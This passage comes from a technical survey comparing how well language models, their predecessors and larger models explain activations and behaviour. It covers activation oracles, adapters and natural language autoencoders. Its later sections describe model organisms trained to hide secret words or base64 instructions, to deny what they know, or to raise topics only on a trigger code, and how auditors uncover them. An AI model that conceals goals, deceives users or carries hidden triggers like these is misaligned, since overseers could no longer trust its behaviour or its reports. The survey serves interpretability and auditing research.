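(54.1 − 48.6) − (64.0 − 41.7) = 5.5 − 22.3 = −16.8.

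The sign has reversed. The outsider in this calculation is also one of the targets, though, so the 16.8 points contain two self-advantages:

- Qwen on itself: 64.0 − 54.1 = 9.9
- Llama on itself: 48.6 − 41.7 = 6.9

If one assumes that the two models benefit equally from explaining themselves, the grid separates completely. Each self-advantage is 16.8 / 2 = 8.4 points. Qwen is the better explainer by 9.9 − 8.4 = 1.5 points. Qwen is also the easier target, by the difference between the column averages:

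(64.0 + 54.1)/2 − (48.6 + 41.7)/2 = 59.05 − 45.15 = 13.9 points.

If the split is equal, Llama's puzzling 5.5-point gain is the 13.9 points it gained from an easier target minus the 8.4 points it lost by explaining a model other than itself. The equal split is assumed for convenience, and testing it would require a third, unrelated explainer.

The raw gap also depends on how the answers are scored. On predicting whether the output would change at all, measured by F1 (which accounts for both false positives and false negatives), Llama scored 77.5 on itself and 73.9 on Qwen, so it no longer appears worse on itself. Qwen scored 80.2 on itself and 75.1 on Llama. The corrected gap is −3.6 − 5.1 = −8.7, which is smaller in magnitude than before but has the same sign.

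The source of the self-advantage is less certain. When the researchers trained explainers without the activation, leaving only the sentence, the block and the token, Qwen's score on itself fell from 64.0 to 59.9 and Llama's from 48.6 to 45.2. Each model still beat the outside explainer, even though the outsider had the activation. More than half of Qwen's 9.9-point advantage and about half of Llama's 6.9-point advantage therefore came from something other than reading the activation. A model asked how it would complete a sentence about Paris can draw on the same computation it uses to complete the sentence, much as in the self-prediction experiments of Binder and colleagues. Other researchers have questioned whether explainers read activations at all.

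### Hints that Llama never learned to explain

The third task, input ablation, concerned behaviour. Li and colleagues added a hint to multiple-choice questions and trained explainers to predict whether removing the hint would change the target's answer and, if so, to which option. This task used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of the base model.

Qwen was right on both points in 62.7% of cases about itself and 33.1% about Llama. Llama was right on both in 18.2% of cases about itself and 14.6% about Qwen. The researchers point out that each model did better on itself than on the other. But Qwen explained Llama far better than Llama explained itself, so Llama had no privileged access in the sense used here, which compares explainers of the same model.

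The correction is unreliable for these numbers. It gives self-advantages that add up to 33.2 points, twice the total for patching, but it assumes that skill adds the same number of points whatever the target. That assumption fails when one explainer has hardly learned the task. Llama named the right option about a quarter of the time, the same as guessing among four, and its overall score on itself was lower after training than before (21.0%).

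The two targets also received different hints. Qwen was told that the answer was, for example, B, while Llama was told that B was the answer to the previous, unrelated question. The researchers chose these wordings so that each model would change its answer often enough to supply examples of both outcomes. That was sensible for training, but some of the difference between the targets may come from the hints.

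*Would this change your answer?*, which trained the same two models on edits to everyday prompts, found that neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other did. This may conflict with Li's results less than it seems to. In Li's study, Qwen also matched Llama at explaining whether Llama's answer would change (59.4 against 58.2). Qwen was much better than Llama at explaining Qwen's own behaviour, but Llama scored close to chance on that task. In the later study, Llama learned to predict Qwen as well as Qwen did.

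Good results with hints may also be weak evidence of good explanations in other settings. *Would this change your answer?* cites a method from Hase and Potts that improved results by 35 points with planted hints but only 2 points on ordinary benchmark questions.

### When the explainer drifts away from the model it learned to explain

In all three tasks, Li and colleagues scored explanations against the frozen target, although training a model to explain its behaviour can change that behaviour. Three members of the team examined this problem in June 2026 in *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained Qwen3 8B to explain how hints affected the original Qwen3 8B, then checked whether the explanations fitted the original or the trained model.

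They added a penalty during training to keep the model's ordinary answers close to the original's. Some answers changed anyway. Although every training example described the original checkpoint, the new checkpoint's explanations matched its own behaviour about 88% of the time and the original's 78.5%. With the new checkpoint as N and the original as O, the raw predecessor gap is

78.5 − 88 = −9.5 points.

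These results all come from questions where the two checkpoints behaved differently. The explanations favoured the new checkpoint 79% of the time, compared with 82% on a similar task about moral judgements and 63% on one about refusals.

To test whether the new checkpoint had become easier to explain, Guo and colleagues trained another copy of the original Qwen on the new checkpoint's behaviour. This copy scored 78.5% on the new checkpoint, no better than the new checkpoint had scored on the original, and well below the new checkpoint's score on itself. This is close to the control that the earlier self-prediction studies lacked, a separate model almost identical to the one it explains. The result suggests that, at least for behaviour, when a model has changed, a closely related model can explain it less well than it explains itself.

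Guo and colleagues propose that the model learns to reuse the computation behind its answers when it explains them. Activation patching supports this, since changes to activations that shifted the model's answer also shifted its explanation, with a correlation of 0.89. Without the penalty, the correlation was 0.53, behaviour drifted much further, and the explanations fitted the original checkpoint better than the new one. The link between answers and explanations therefore seems to depend on the training labels staying roughly true of the model as it changes. In one experiment, about 70% agreement was enough. Guo and colleagues also found some evidence against this account when they varied the speed of learning.

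A newer checkpoint can also learn something that its relative never did. The researchers trained one model on answers to nonsense questions alongside the usual explanations of hints. It correctly explained its behaviour on those questions 90.5% of the time, although it was never trained to explain that behaviour. A checkpoint that had not learned the nonsense answers explained the same behaviour no better than chance. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 may differ in this way on whatever Meta's further training added, even though their averages are nearly equal.

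### Larger targets and the comparisons not run

The targets in Li's study had 8 or 9 billion parameters, and the newest dated from 2025. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) tests a larger model, Qwen3.6 27B, by training it in an added "observer" role that answers questions about what the model has done in a conversation, such as whether it lied or gave in to the user. On held-out tests, the observer distinguished bad behaviour from good with an average AUC of 0.907. Two larger outside models that learned from the same data reached 0.684 and 0.647.

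That gap probably overstates privileged access. A more capable outside model with no special training scored 0.828 by reading the conversations. The trained outside models scored lower, so something about the training seems not to have suited them. The observer led the best outside model by about 0.08, and that lead fell to about zero when both could reason before answering. The comparison included no relative of Qwen3.6.

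The Llama study lacks the models' scores on their own features, which are needed to assess how they explain their predecessors. Instruct scored 77.1 on the base model's features and the 70B model scored 74.1 on its smaller sibling's, but nobody knows how either would score on its own. If either did much worse on itself, the raw gap would be positive and would need the same correction as the patching scores.

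This comparison takes more work with feature descriptions, because each new target needs its own sparse autoencoders and labels, and their quality may differ between targets. Patching avoids both problems, since the experimenter can get the right answers by running the target. Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B, which is from a different model family, could each be trained to explain the three Llama models, for a total of twelve fine-tuning runs on small models. Scoring the explainers separately on prompts where the Llama models respond differently would keep the average from hiding a real gap.

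## Larger models reading the activations of smaller ones

Llama 3.1 70B may have gained no advantage in describing its 8B sibling's features because the projection translated them poorly. Two studies from 2026 put more work into the translation. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) had a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model describe features of its 1B and 4B siblings. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) used Qwen models of several sizes to answer questions about the activations of Llama, Gemma and Yi models. Both studies use *verbalizers*, models trained to take activations as input and describe them in words. An *adapter*, a small trained component, converts the target's activations into a form the verbalizer can use.

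### What an adapter does

Like the projection for Llama 3.1 70B, an adapter has to account for two differences between models. Their activations have different widths, such as 4,096 numbers in Llama 3.1 8B and 2,560 in Qwen3 4B, and they represent the same concept with different combinations of numbers.

Suppose a small model's activations have two numbers, and adding 1 to the first makes the model treat a text as more about cities. Suppose also that in a larger model, whose activations have three numbers, adding 2 to the second and subtracting 1 from the third has the same effect. An adapter that has learned this correspondence converts (1, 0) into (0, 2, −1).

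The Gemma adapters are of the simplest kind, a matrix W and a list of constants b:

adapter(x) = Wx + b.

Meng and colleagues trained them much as Li and colleagues had fitted their pre-trained projection, by running the same web pages through both models. They adjusted W and b to make the squared distance between Wx + b and y as small as possible on average, where x and y are the pair of activations that the small model and the 27B model produce at the same token. Nobody has to label anything for this, so data is cheap, and the adapter for the 1B model trained on about 25 million pairs. Translating a feature needs only W, because a feature is a change in an activation:

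adapter(h + v) − adapter(h) = Wv,

where h is any activation, v is the feature's direction, and b cancels.

The researchers connected layers about a quarter of the way through each model, relying on the finding in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) that layers at corresponding depths tend to represent the same texts as similar. One layer may not be enough, though. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026), Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues translated activations between seven models of 1B to 8B parameters and got better results when the adapter could use several neighbouring layers.

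*Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) tested how much information a simple translation of this kind preserves. The researchers ran text through the early layers of Gemma 2 2B, translated the activations, and fed them into the later layers of Gemma 2 9B. The prediction loss was 39% higher than when the 9B model ran on its own. But translating the 2B model's activations into the 9B format and back raised the 2B model's loss by less than 1%, so the translation kept nearly everything the smaller model needed. The higher loss in the first test seems to have come from missing information that the 9B model's own early layers would have computed.

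A close numerical fit also doesn't guarantee that the receiving model can use the result. Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, trained an adapter from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M whose output pointed in almost the same direction as the real activations (a cosine similarity of 0.97, where 1 is perfect). When they replaced the larger model's own activations with the translated ones, its accuracy fell from 8.8% to 0.3%, and correcting the scale of the translated activations raised it only to 0.8%. These models could barely do the task to begin with, and the receiving model wasn't trained to read activations, so the result is a reason for caution about adapters but doesn't establish how well verbalizers work.

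### A 27B model describes its siblings' features

Meng and colleagues first trained each Gemma 3 model to describe its own sparse autoencoder features. They added a feature's direction to the model's activations at four tokens of a fixed prompt, scaled to a fifth of the activations' average length. They then trained the layers above that point to produce the feature's label from Neuronpedia. They filtered the labels heavily because only 11.5% of a sample of 200 features they checked by hand had both a coherent pattern and an accurate label. The score is the percentage of descriptions that another language model judged to agree with the label. The judge accepted broader, narrower or closely associated concepts.

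The 1B and 4B models each learned from 24,000 labelled features of their own. The 27B model learned from 48,000 labelled features of its own, then read the small models' features through the adapters without training on any labels for them.

| Target | Explainer | Standard labels (1,000 features) | Strictly filtered labels (1,000 features) | Strictly filtered, low-numbered features (200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
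| Gemma 3 1B | Itself | 17.6 | 14.7 | 35.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 27B with adapter | 18.2 | 17.4 | 39.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Itself | 37.6 | 39.4 | 56.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 27B with adapter | 32.8 | 32.1 | 49.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Itself | 52.3 | 56.1 | 80.5 |

The low-numbered features are those that the autoencoder's training gives priority in rebuilding activations, and every model found them easier to describe.

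With the 27B model as N, the successor advantage over the 1B model is positive on all three test sets, at 0.6, 2.7 and 3.5 points. Over the 4B model it is negative on all three, at −4.8, −7.3 and −7.0. (N is larger here, not newer, since the three models belong to one generation.)

The 27B model's advantage over the 1B model is uncertain. Across the two sets of 1,000 features, the 27B model described 356 features correctly and the 1B model 323. An earlier version of the 1B verbalizer, trained on only 12,000 labels, described 342 correctly and beat the 27B model on the standard labels, with 19.6%. The researchers trained each system once, so differences of this size could be luck, but the 27B model's losses to the 4B model are larger and harder to attribute to chance. The researchers also used the 200 low-numbered features to choose which checkpoint of each adapter to keep, which inflates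 the adapters' scores in the last column.

Neither comparison is a fair test of privileged access, because the explainers had different evidence. It is perhaps more impressive that the 27B model came so close to the 4B model. On the standard labels, it scored 32.8%, against 32.9% for a 4B verbalizer trained on 12,000 labelled features, and it was about three points behind on the other sets. An adapter can replace a good deal of labelling for someone who has a good verbalizer for one model and no labels for another.

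### When the larger model comes out ahead

The successor advantage can be split into two parts that the published scores give separately:

q(N,O) − q(O,O) = [q(N,N) − q(O,O)] − [q(N,N) − q(N,O)].

The first bracket is how far the small model falls short of the large one when each describes itself. The second is how much the large model loses when it moves from its own features to translated ones. On the strictly filtered labels, the numbers are:

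| Target | Small model's shortfall | Large model's loss in translation | Successor advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 56.1 − 14.7 = 41.4 | 56.1 − 17.4 = 38.7 | +2.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.1 − 39.4 = 16.7 | 56.1 − 32.1 = 24.0 | −7.3 |

The 27B model was worse at describing the 1B model's features than the 4B model's. It beat the 1B model only because the 1B model described its own features so badly. The 4B model already described its own features fairly well, and the 27B model's extra ability did not make up for what was lost in translating the 4B model's activations.

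The raw predecessor gap is the loss in translation with its sign reversed, or −38.7 and −24.0 points. If the large model could not read its own features, the gap would be positive. However, the gap combines errors from the adapter with any difference in how hard the features are to describe, and no outside model read the features of all three models.

Another experiment in the study suggests that the adapter caused much of the loss. When the researchers injected the 27B model's own features at a twentieth of their usual strength, its scores fell to 18.9, 16.2 and 44.5, close to its scores on the 1B model's features at full strength. The adapter may therefore have passed on only a faint version of each feature, though features that were harder to describe could give the same scores.

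A better adapter might therefore reverse the 4B result. Sudakov and colleagues compared their adapter with a version that used only the layer at the same relative depth. For translations from smaller models to larger ones, the share of activations that could be matched to the right counterpart was 0.81 with their adapter and 0.69 with the single-layer version.

The choice of layer may also have made the advantage of a larger explainer look smaller. Both adapters start from early layers, where the small models were at or near their best. At the deepest layer tested, the 1B model described only about 4% to 6% of its features correctly on the standard labels, and the 4B model 11% to 14%, probably because few layers remained to turn the injected direction into words. A larger explainer could receive the same features at an early layer and have most of its layers left to do this. Nobody has published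 that comparison.

### One explainer for several targets

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* gives an explainer one activation from the target model and a question about the passage the target was reading, such as which country a place is in, but not the passage itself. The 1,500 test questions cover facts, classification (the tone of a tweet, for example) and one-sentence summaries.

The adapter is also much larger, with about 241 million parameters. It expands one Llama activation into 64 vectors, which take the place of 64 tokens in Qwen's prompt. In the first stage of training, Qwen stays frozen while the adapter learns to convert activations into input from which Qwen can write out the passage. The second stage trains the adapter further, together with a LoRA correction to Qwen, on about 950,000 question-answer pairs. The Gemma adapters were never trained on the task itself.

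Most of the experiments use Qwen3 4B as the explainer for every target, with a separate adapter for each. Its scores were similar across targets from different companies and highest for the largest target, Yi-1.5 34B, which has more than eight times as many parameters as the explainer. Larger targets were much harder to explain in OpenAI's neuron study, but the questions here are about the passage the target has read, and a larger target's activations may retain more information about it.

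The researchers varied the size of the explainer for one target model, Llama 3.1 8B. ROUGE-L measures how many words an answer and a reference answer share in the same order, and BERTScore measures how similar they are in meaning.

| Explainer of Llama 3.1 8B | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.239 | 0.323 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.274 | 0.369 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.283 | 0.368 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (itself) | 0.286 | 0.379 |
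| Qwen3 14B | 0.296 | 0.388 |

The researchers compared self-explanation only with the 4B explainer. Llama explained itself slightly better than the 4B explainer did, by 0.012 in ROUGE-L (95% interval 0.002 to 0.022), and nearly all of the difference came from questions about facts. Gemma 3 4B had no reliable advantage in explaining itself over Qwen3 4B, which is the same size. Gemma 3 12B generally explained itself a little better than Qwen3 4B explained it.

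Among the larger explainers, Qwen3 8B, an unrelated model of Llama's size, nearly matched Llama, and Qwen3 14B beat it on both measures. Qwen3 14B's lead of about 0.01 is the only successor advantage in the study and, going by the interval above, is near the limit of what 1,500 questions can detect. Some of that lead may also be due to style, because Qwen3 14B wrote the questions and the reference answers, and answers score higher on both measures when they resemble the reference.

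### What the adapter contributes and what the explainer contributes

An explainer could give good answers by using information in the activation or by learning what answers usually look like. The researchers removed parts of the system one at a time to distinguish between these possibilities.

Qwen3 4B without an adapter or fine-tuning did badly, especially on facts, so the questions can't be answered from general knowledge alone. Adding an adapter with random weights didn't help, and one that had completed only the first training stage helped a little. Fine-tuning Qwen on the questions without giving it the activation raised its classification scores substantially, but only the complete system did well on facts and summaries.

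Fine-tuning therefore seems to teach the explainer what kind of answer to give, and the adapter supplies the details specific to the passage. A classification score is weak evidence that an explainer has read the activation, because the explainer can get much of that score without it. This evidence doesn't settle whether explainers in general read activations or infer their answers from the text, but it suggests that questions about facts in the passage are a better test than classification.

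An explainer trained on one target can also be reused for another. The researchers took a Qwen3 4B that had been fine-tuned to answer questions about its own activations, froze it, and trained only a new adapter for Llama. This scored a ROUGE-L of 0.257, compared with 0.274 after full training. In the reverse direction, a Qwen fine-tuned on Llama's activations and given a new adapter for its own did as well as one trained on its own activations from the start (0.260 against 0.254). The ability to answer questions about activations seems to be general, and the adapter can hold most of what is specific to a target. However, the adapter is itself a sizeable network, so it may do some of the interpreting as well as the translating.

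This helps to reconcile the two studies. Llama 3.1 8B describes itself about as well as an unrelated model of its size describes it, so it is not a poor describer, yet a larger outside model slightly outperformed it. The studies trained their adapters differently. Qwen's adapter had trained on hundreds of thousands of answers about Llama's activations, so little information was lost and the explainer could use its extra ability. Gemma's adapters had only learned to match one model's activations to another's, and they lost so much information that the 27B model's ability gave it an advantage only over the weakest describer. In the Llama study, training on labelled examples had also closed most of Qwen3 8B's gap.

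### Content that the small model never represented

A more capable explainer may also use its greater knowledge to fill gaps in what it reads from an activation. One test passage in *Universal Activation Verbalizer* describes Bacqueville as a commune in Normandy in northern France, and the explainer is asked which country it is in. An explainer that recovered only "Normandy" from the activation could still answer "France" and get full credit, whether or not the target model had represented the country. In this case the target probably did represent it, because it had just processed the word "France".

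Larger explainers can fill more gaps of this kind, and explainer size mattered more for facts than for classification. Some of the improvement with size may therefore come from the explainer's own knowledge. The control without an activation doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that the explainer needs some clue from the target.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that descriptions often reflected the explainer's knowledge of the world more than the target's. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports the same problem when verbalizers answered questions about topics censored in Chinese models. Feature descriptions are only a few words long, which leaves less room for added facts, but the 27B Gemma model still produced tidy phrases when it had little reason to. When Meng and colleagues reversed the direction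 of a feature for "lessons learned", the model answered "lesson plan", even though the reverse of a direction in a sparse autoencoder doesn't generally represent anything.

If the target model explained its own activations, there would be no difference in knowledge between explainer and target, but the explainer could still make up details. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* used two language models to grade a sample of answers that appear to come from Qwen3 4B reading its own activations. On factual questions, 64% to 70% of the answers were at least roughly on topic, but only 24% to 30% got the details at least partly right. Given an activation from a news item about Syria pulling its security forces out of parts of Lebanon, the explainer described Lebanese forces moving into a refugee camp to keep out Palestinians.

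Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found a similar problem in natural language autoencoders, in which one model describes an activation in words and another reconstructs the activation from that description. They studied four autoencoders from Anthropic's public release, each built for the model it explains. More than three quarters of the claims in the explanations were either unsupported or contradicted by the text the target model had read. The explanations were still useful for predicting properties of the text.

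Measuring how much a larger explainer adds of its own would require questions that it can answer and the target can't. If the explainer gives those answers when asked what the target's activation contains, they can't have come from the target. A model and its predecessor would suit this test well, because the newer model's training data usually covers events that happened after the older model's training data ended.

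## Explainers trained on one version and applied to a later one

Developers fine-tune models much more often than anyone trains a verbalizer, so an auditor may only have a verbalizer made for an earlier version of the model. An older model then explains a newer one, which is q(O,N) in the notation of the first section. Llama 3 8B described the features of Llama 3.1 8B well, but it had first been trained on labelled features of Llama 3.1, whereas a reused verbalizer has had no training on the new version.

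An explainer trained on one version of a model won't necessarily work on a later one. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, a checkpoint that had never learned some nonsense answers could not explain the behaviour of a checkpoint that had. A verbalizer has more information, because it receives the new version's activations. If fine-tuning leaves the format of those activations mostly intact, the verbalizer may be able to read content from them that it never learned.

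### Training an activation oracle

An *activation oracle* is a verbalizer that has learned to answer questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made one each for Qwen3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Haiku 3.5 by fine-tuning a copy of the model itself. For the open models, the training data came to about a million examples:

- In 600,000 examples, the oracle received activations from a stretch of text and had to write the words just before or after it. This task needs no labels.
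- Another 336,000 were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive.
- The remaining 64,000 were questions about an assistant's hidden instructions, such as what tone they called for.

The oracle's prompt contains a question in ordinary words and a row of placeholder tokens, one for each activation. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add each of the target's activations to the oracle's own activation at the matching placeholder:

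h′ = h + |h| × v / |v|,

where h is the oracle's activation, v is the target's, and |h| and |v| are their lengths. In a model with only two numbers per activation, suppose h is (3, 4), which has length 5, and v is (0, 20), which has length 20. The formula shrinks v to (0, 5) and gives h′ = (3, 9). The target's activation therefore always arrives as strong as the oracle's own. This helps with later versions, whose activations may be longer or shorter than the original's, and it lets the oracle read the difference between two activations, which is usually short. In early trials, the researchers had replaced h with v instead of adding them. The activations at the placeholders then grew as much as 100,000-fold during training.

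Training the oracles took about 10 hours on one H100 processor for Qwen3 8B and 90 processor-hours on the newer H200 for Llama 3.3 70B. All the training activations came from the original model. Karvonen and colleagues then applied the oracles unchanged to fine-tuned versions.

### Secrets that only the later version learned

The fine-tuned versions were *model organisms*, models that researchers train to have a known hidden trait so that they can test methods for finding it. The Taboo organisms were 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B, each trained to help a user guess a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. The prompt did not contain the word, and the original model had not been trained to treat it as a secret, so the oracle could find it only in the new version's activations. The oracle named the right word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

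The size of that lead depends on which activations the oracle reads. An oracle trained only on the questions about hidden instructions scored 4.4% on Taboo when it read every token of the prompt, and 21.6% when it read only the token that opens the assistant's reply. An auditor who doesn't know the secret cannot find out which choice works best.

In another set of organisms, Llama 3.3 70B had learned to decode and follow an instruction written in base64, a way of encoding text, and never to reveal it. The oracle recovered the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best interpretability baseline. This is weaker evidence that the oracle can read what fine-tuning taught, because the secret is in the prompt. Models in the third set had learned to assume that the user was of a particular gender while denying that they knew it, and the oracle also beat the interpretability baselines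 there.

Black-box methods, which use only the model's inputs and outputs, were harder to beat. The most successful one had the fine-tuned model continue a message that began "The secret is". The oracles matched or exceeded the best black-box result on two of the three kinds of secret and did worse on the third.

Asking the model directly also worked much better than using the oracle for ordinary facts. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on the invented tastes of 100 fictional people, then gave the oracle activations from a prompt containing only a person's name. Oracles for the open models correctly named attributes such as the person's favourite food about 14% of the time, and the oracle for Haiku 3.5 did so about 35% of the time. The fine-tuned open models answered over 80% of such questions correctly when asked directly.

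The newer models and the oracles had different evidence, so this result doesn't establish that the newer models had privileged access. A model answering a question about Ahmed Hassan's favourite food can retrieve the food from its weights, while the activations at his name may never contain it. Question format also mattered. On yes-or-no questions, the fine-tuned models fell to about 55%, close to chance, and the oracles for Llama and Qwen did better than the models they were reading.

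Measuring privileged access would require a second oracle, trained from the fine-tuned model and reading the same activations as the first. Karvonen and colleagues did not train one. When Anthropic's researchers used a natural language autoencoder (NLA) to audit a deliberately altered Haiku 3.5, they initialized the NLA from the altered model, as they would for a production model. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, point out that the NLA's initial weights therefore held implicit knowledge of the documents behind the alteration. They did not build an NLA from the unaltered Haiku, so it is unclear how much that knowledge helped.

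### Natural language autoencoders on fine-tuned copies

An NLA describes an activation without being asked a question, unlike an oracle. Anthropic has released NLAs for Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied these NLAs unchanged to twelve Taboo organisms, which are versions of the four models fine-tuned to conceal the word "moon", "ship" or "snow".

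The descriptions named the concealed word at 14% to 27% of token positions, depending on the organism. None of the four prompts contained any of the three words, so the verbalizers were not just repeating the prompt. At positions where organisms made from the same model had read identical text, the description named the organism's own word 12% to 25% of the time and another organism's word no more than 2.8% of the time. The descriptions therefore depended on what fine-tuning had taught the model, even when the text was the same. An auditor reading descriptions from many positions could notice that one word recurred, though the researchers knew in advance which word to look for.

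In October 2026 an overlapping team measured how well the same NLAs rebuild the activations of fine-tuned models from the descriptions. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, used two measures that share a denominator:

reconstruction score = 1 − (average squared error) / V

activation shift = (squared distance between the new and old activations) / V

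V is how much the original model's activations vary across neutral prompts. A reconstruction score of 1 is perfect. A shift of 1 means fine-tuning moved an activation about as far as activations typically differ between neutral prompts. The researchers tested 20 Taboo organisms for each model on neutral prompts and on prompts that demanded the secret word.

| Model | Median shift, neutral prompts | Median shift, secret-word prompts | Change in score, neutral prompts | Change in score, secret-word prompts |
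|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.088 | 0.300 | +0.091 | +0.101 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.097 | 0.263 | +0.045 | −0.019 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.101 | 0.516 | +0.048 | −0.045 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.177 | 0.720 | −0.075 | −0.309 |

The change in score, q(O,N) − q(O,O), is the mirror image of the predecessor gap and has the same weakness. Qwen's NLA scored higher on the fine-tuned copies than on the model it was trained for, probably because fine-tuning made the activations easier to describe rather than because the NLA was better at interpreting the new models.

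Only Llama's NLA lost much accuracy. Fine-tuning moved Llama's activations furthest, and its NLA also lost more accuracy per unit of movement (0.28, against at most 0.10 for the others). Even so, it scored about as well on the fine-tuned copies as Qwen's NLA did on the original Qwen. Llama is the largest of the four models, and if its size caused the greater loss, overseers of much larger models could face the same problem. But it is also the only model from the Llama family, so the cause may be something about that model or its NLA.

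The loss per unit of shift also roughly indicates how much of the change the NLAs captured. An NLA that described each activation as if fine-tuning had never happened would lose about one unit of score per unit of shift, provided the shift was unrelated to its existing errors, but all four NLAs lost far less than that.

### Describing the difference between two versions

Most of what an activation contains is the same before and after a light fine-tune. Subtracting the old version's activation from the new one's, at the same token of the same prompt, removes the shared part:

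d = h(N) − h(O).

Neither oracles nor NLAs had trained on such differences. Blasi Núñez and colleagues first used word analogies to test whether NLA descriptions reflect arithmetic on activations. For example, subtracting the activation for "Paris" from the one for "France" and adding the one for "Rome" should give something like "Italy". At the word's own position, 80% to 87% of descriptions named the expected word, and almost none mentioned the subtracted one.

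Blasi Núñez and colleagues then had the NLAs describe differences between the Taboo organisms and their original models on neutral prompts. For most organisms, at least some descriptions named the secret word. The most informative tokens usually came before the user's message, in the fixed text that sets up the conversation. The activations there are the same whatever the user writes, so an auditor can sometimes recover the word without designing a prompt or having the new model write anything. But false alarms are a problem, since Qwen's NLA mentioned "book" in 40% of the descriptions for organisms with other secrets. The researchers recommend comparing descriptions across several fine-tunes before interpreting them.

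A broader test used three copies of Qwen2.5 7B fine-tuned on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or encouragement of dangerous sports. An auditing agent received descriptions of the activation differences and had to work out what the fine-tuning was about. Another language model graded its answer from 1 to 5. The competing methods included an activation oracle trained for Qwen2.5 7B and the Activation Difference Lens, which needs no training. The lens decodes words directly from the difference and adds the difference to a model's activations to see how its writing changes. A black-box agent had no descriptions but could send up to five prompts to the original and fine-tuned models.

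| Fine-tuned on | Activation Difference Lens | Activation oracle | NLA | Black-box agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Average | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

All three ways of reading activations beat the black-box agent on average, but only five prompts were allowed. The ranking of the other methods changes from one organism to the next, so three organisms are too few to show which is best. The NLA's descriptions tended to open with a label for the style of text, such as "Blog-style article tone", and mention finance only in passing. The agent mistook the repeated label for the main finding.

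Karvonen and colleagues had run a similar test on six organisms, in which their oracle and the Activation Difference Lens both scored about 2 out of 5. A 2 means that the agent identified the subject, such as finance, but not that the advice was bad. Half of each organism's training data was ordinary chat, included to avoid leaving unrealistically obvious traces, and most of the organisms behaved normally outside their subject, so there may have been little more for the agent to find.

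Training on differences helped one NLA much more than the other. Blasi Núñez and colleagues rewarded the NLAs' verbalizers for naming the secret words of six organisms and tested them on seven others. The share of descriptions that named the right word rose from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 5.9% to 10.0% for Gemma 3 12B.

### Teaching a fine-tuned model to describe its own change

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, had the new version describe itself. They made thousands of fine-tuned copies of one original model, each with a known change, and trained a single LoRA adapter that could be added to any of them. Unlike the adapters in the previous section, this one changes weights and does not translate activations. A copy with the adapter attached should answer a question about how it differs from the original. The training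 used the same kind of loss as Li and colleagues' explainers and adjusted only the adapter. Goel and colleagues then attached the adapter to copies that were not used in its training. The explainer is therefore the new version plus an adapter trained on other copies of the same original, which is self-explanation in the loose sense.

In the main test, each copy had learned to bring up a secret topic, such as basketball, but only when the user's message began with a certain code. Goel and colleagues trained the adapter on 4,660 copies, tested it on 100 more, and graded the answers from 1 to 5. Copies of Qwen3 4B averaged 4.76 with the adapter. Without it, the same copies scored 1.21 when asked what topic they had been trained on, so fine-tuning alone had not enabled them to describe the change. Another model that guessed the topic from the copies' replies to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38.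 An interviewer who already knew the code could do about as well as the adapter, but a real auditor wouldn't know it.

The adapter also worked when an invisible character replaced the code as the trigger, but it could not name the triggers. A version trained to report the three-digit code failed on all 100 test copies for each of five models, no better than guessing. Goel and colleagues suggest that finding the trigger is harder than reporting the topic because the model has to run its own detector backwards, whereas to report the topic it only has to produce some form of the behaviour.

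A second adapter learned to state the headline behind the 100 invented news stories that a copy had trained on. It scored 4.22 for Qwen3 4B. Each adapter failed at the other's task. The topic adapter scored 1.25 on headlines and the headline adapter scored 1.22 on topics, barely above the minimum of 1. This failure matters more than the high scores because an overseer of a new release won't know in advance what kind of change to train an adapter for. Goel and colleagues think more varied training data might fix it.

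*LoRAcles* describes a more general approach, in which a separate model reads the fine-tuning weights as input and answers questions about them. The readers for Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.3 70B were trained on up to 100,000 fine-tunes and got the best results so far on *AuditBench* (2026), a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours. However, they often made things up and reported only the most prominent changes, which limits their use on broader fine-tunes.

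### From light fine-tunes to new generations

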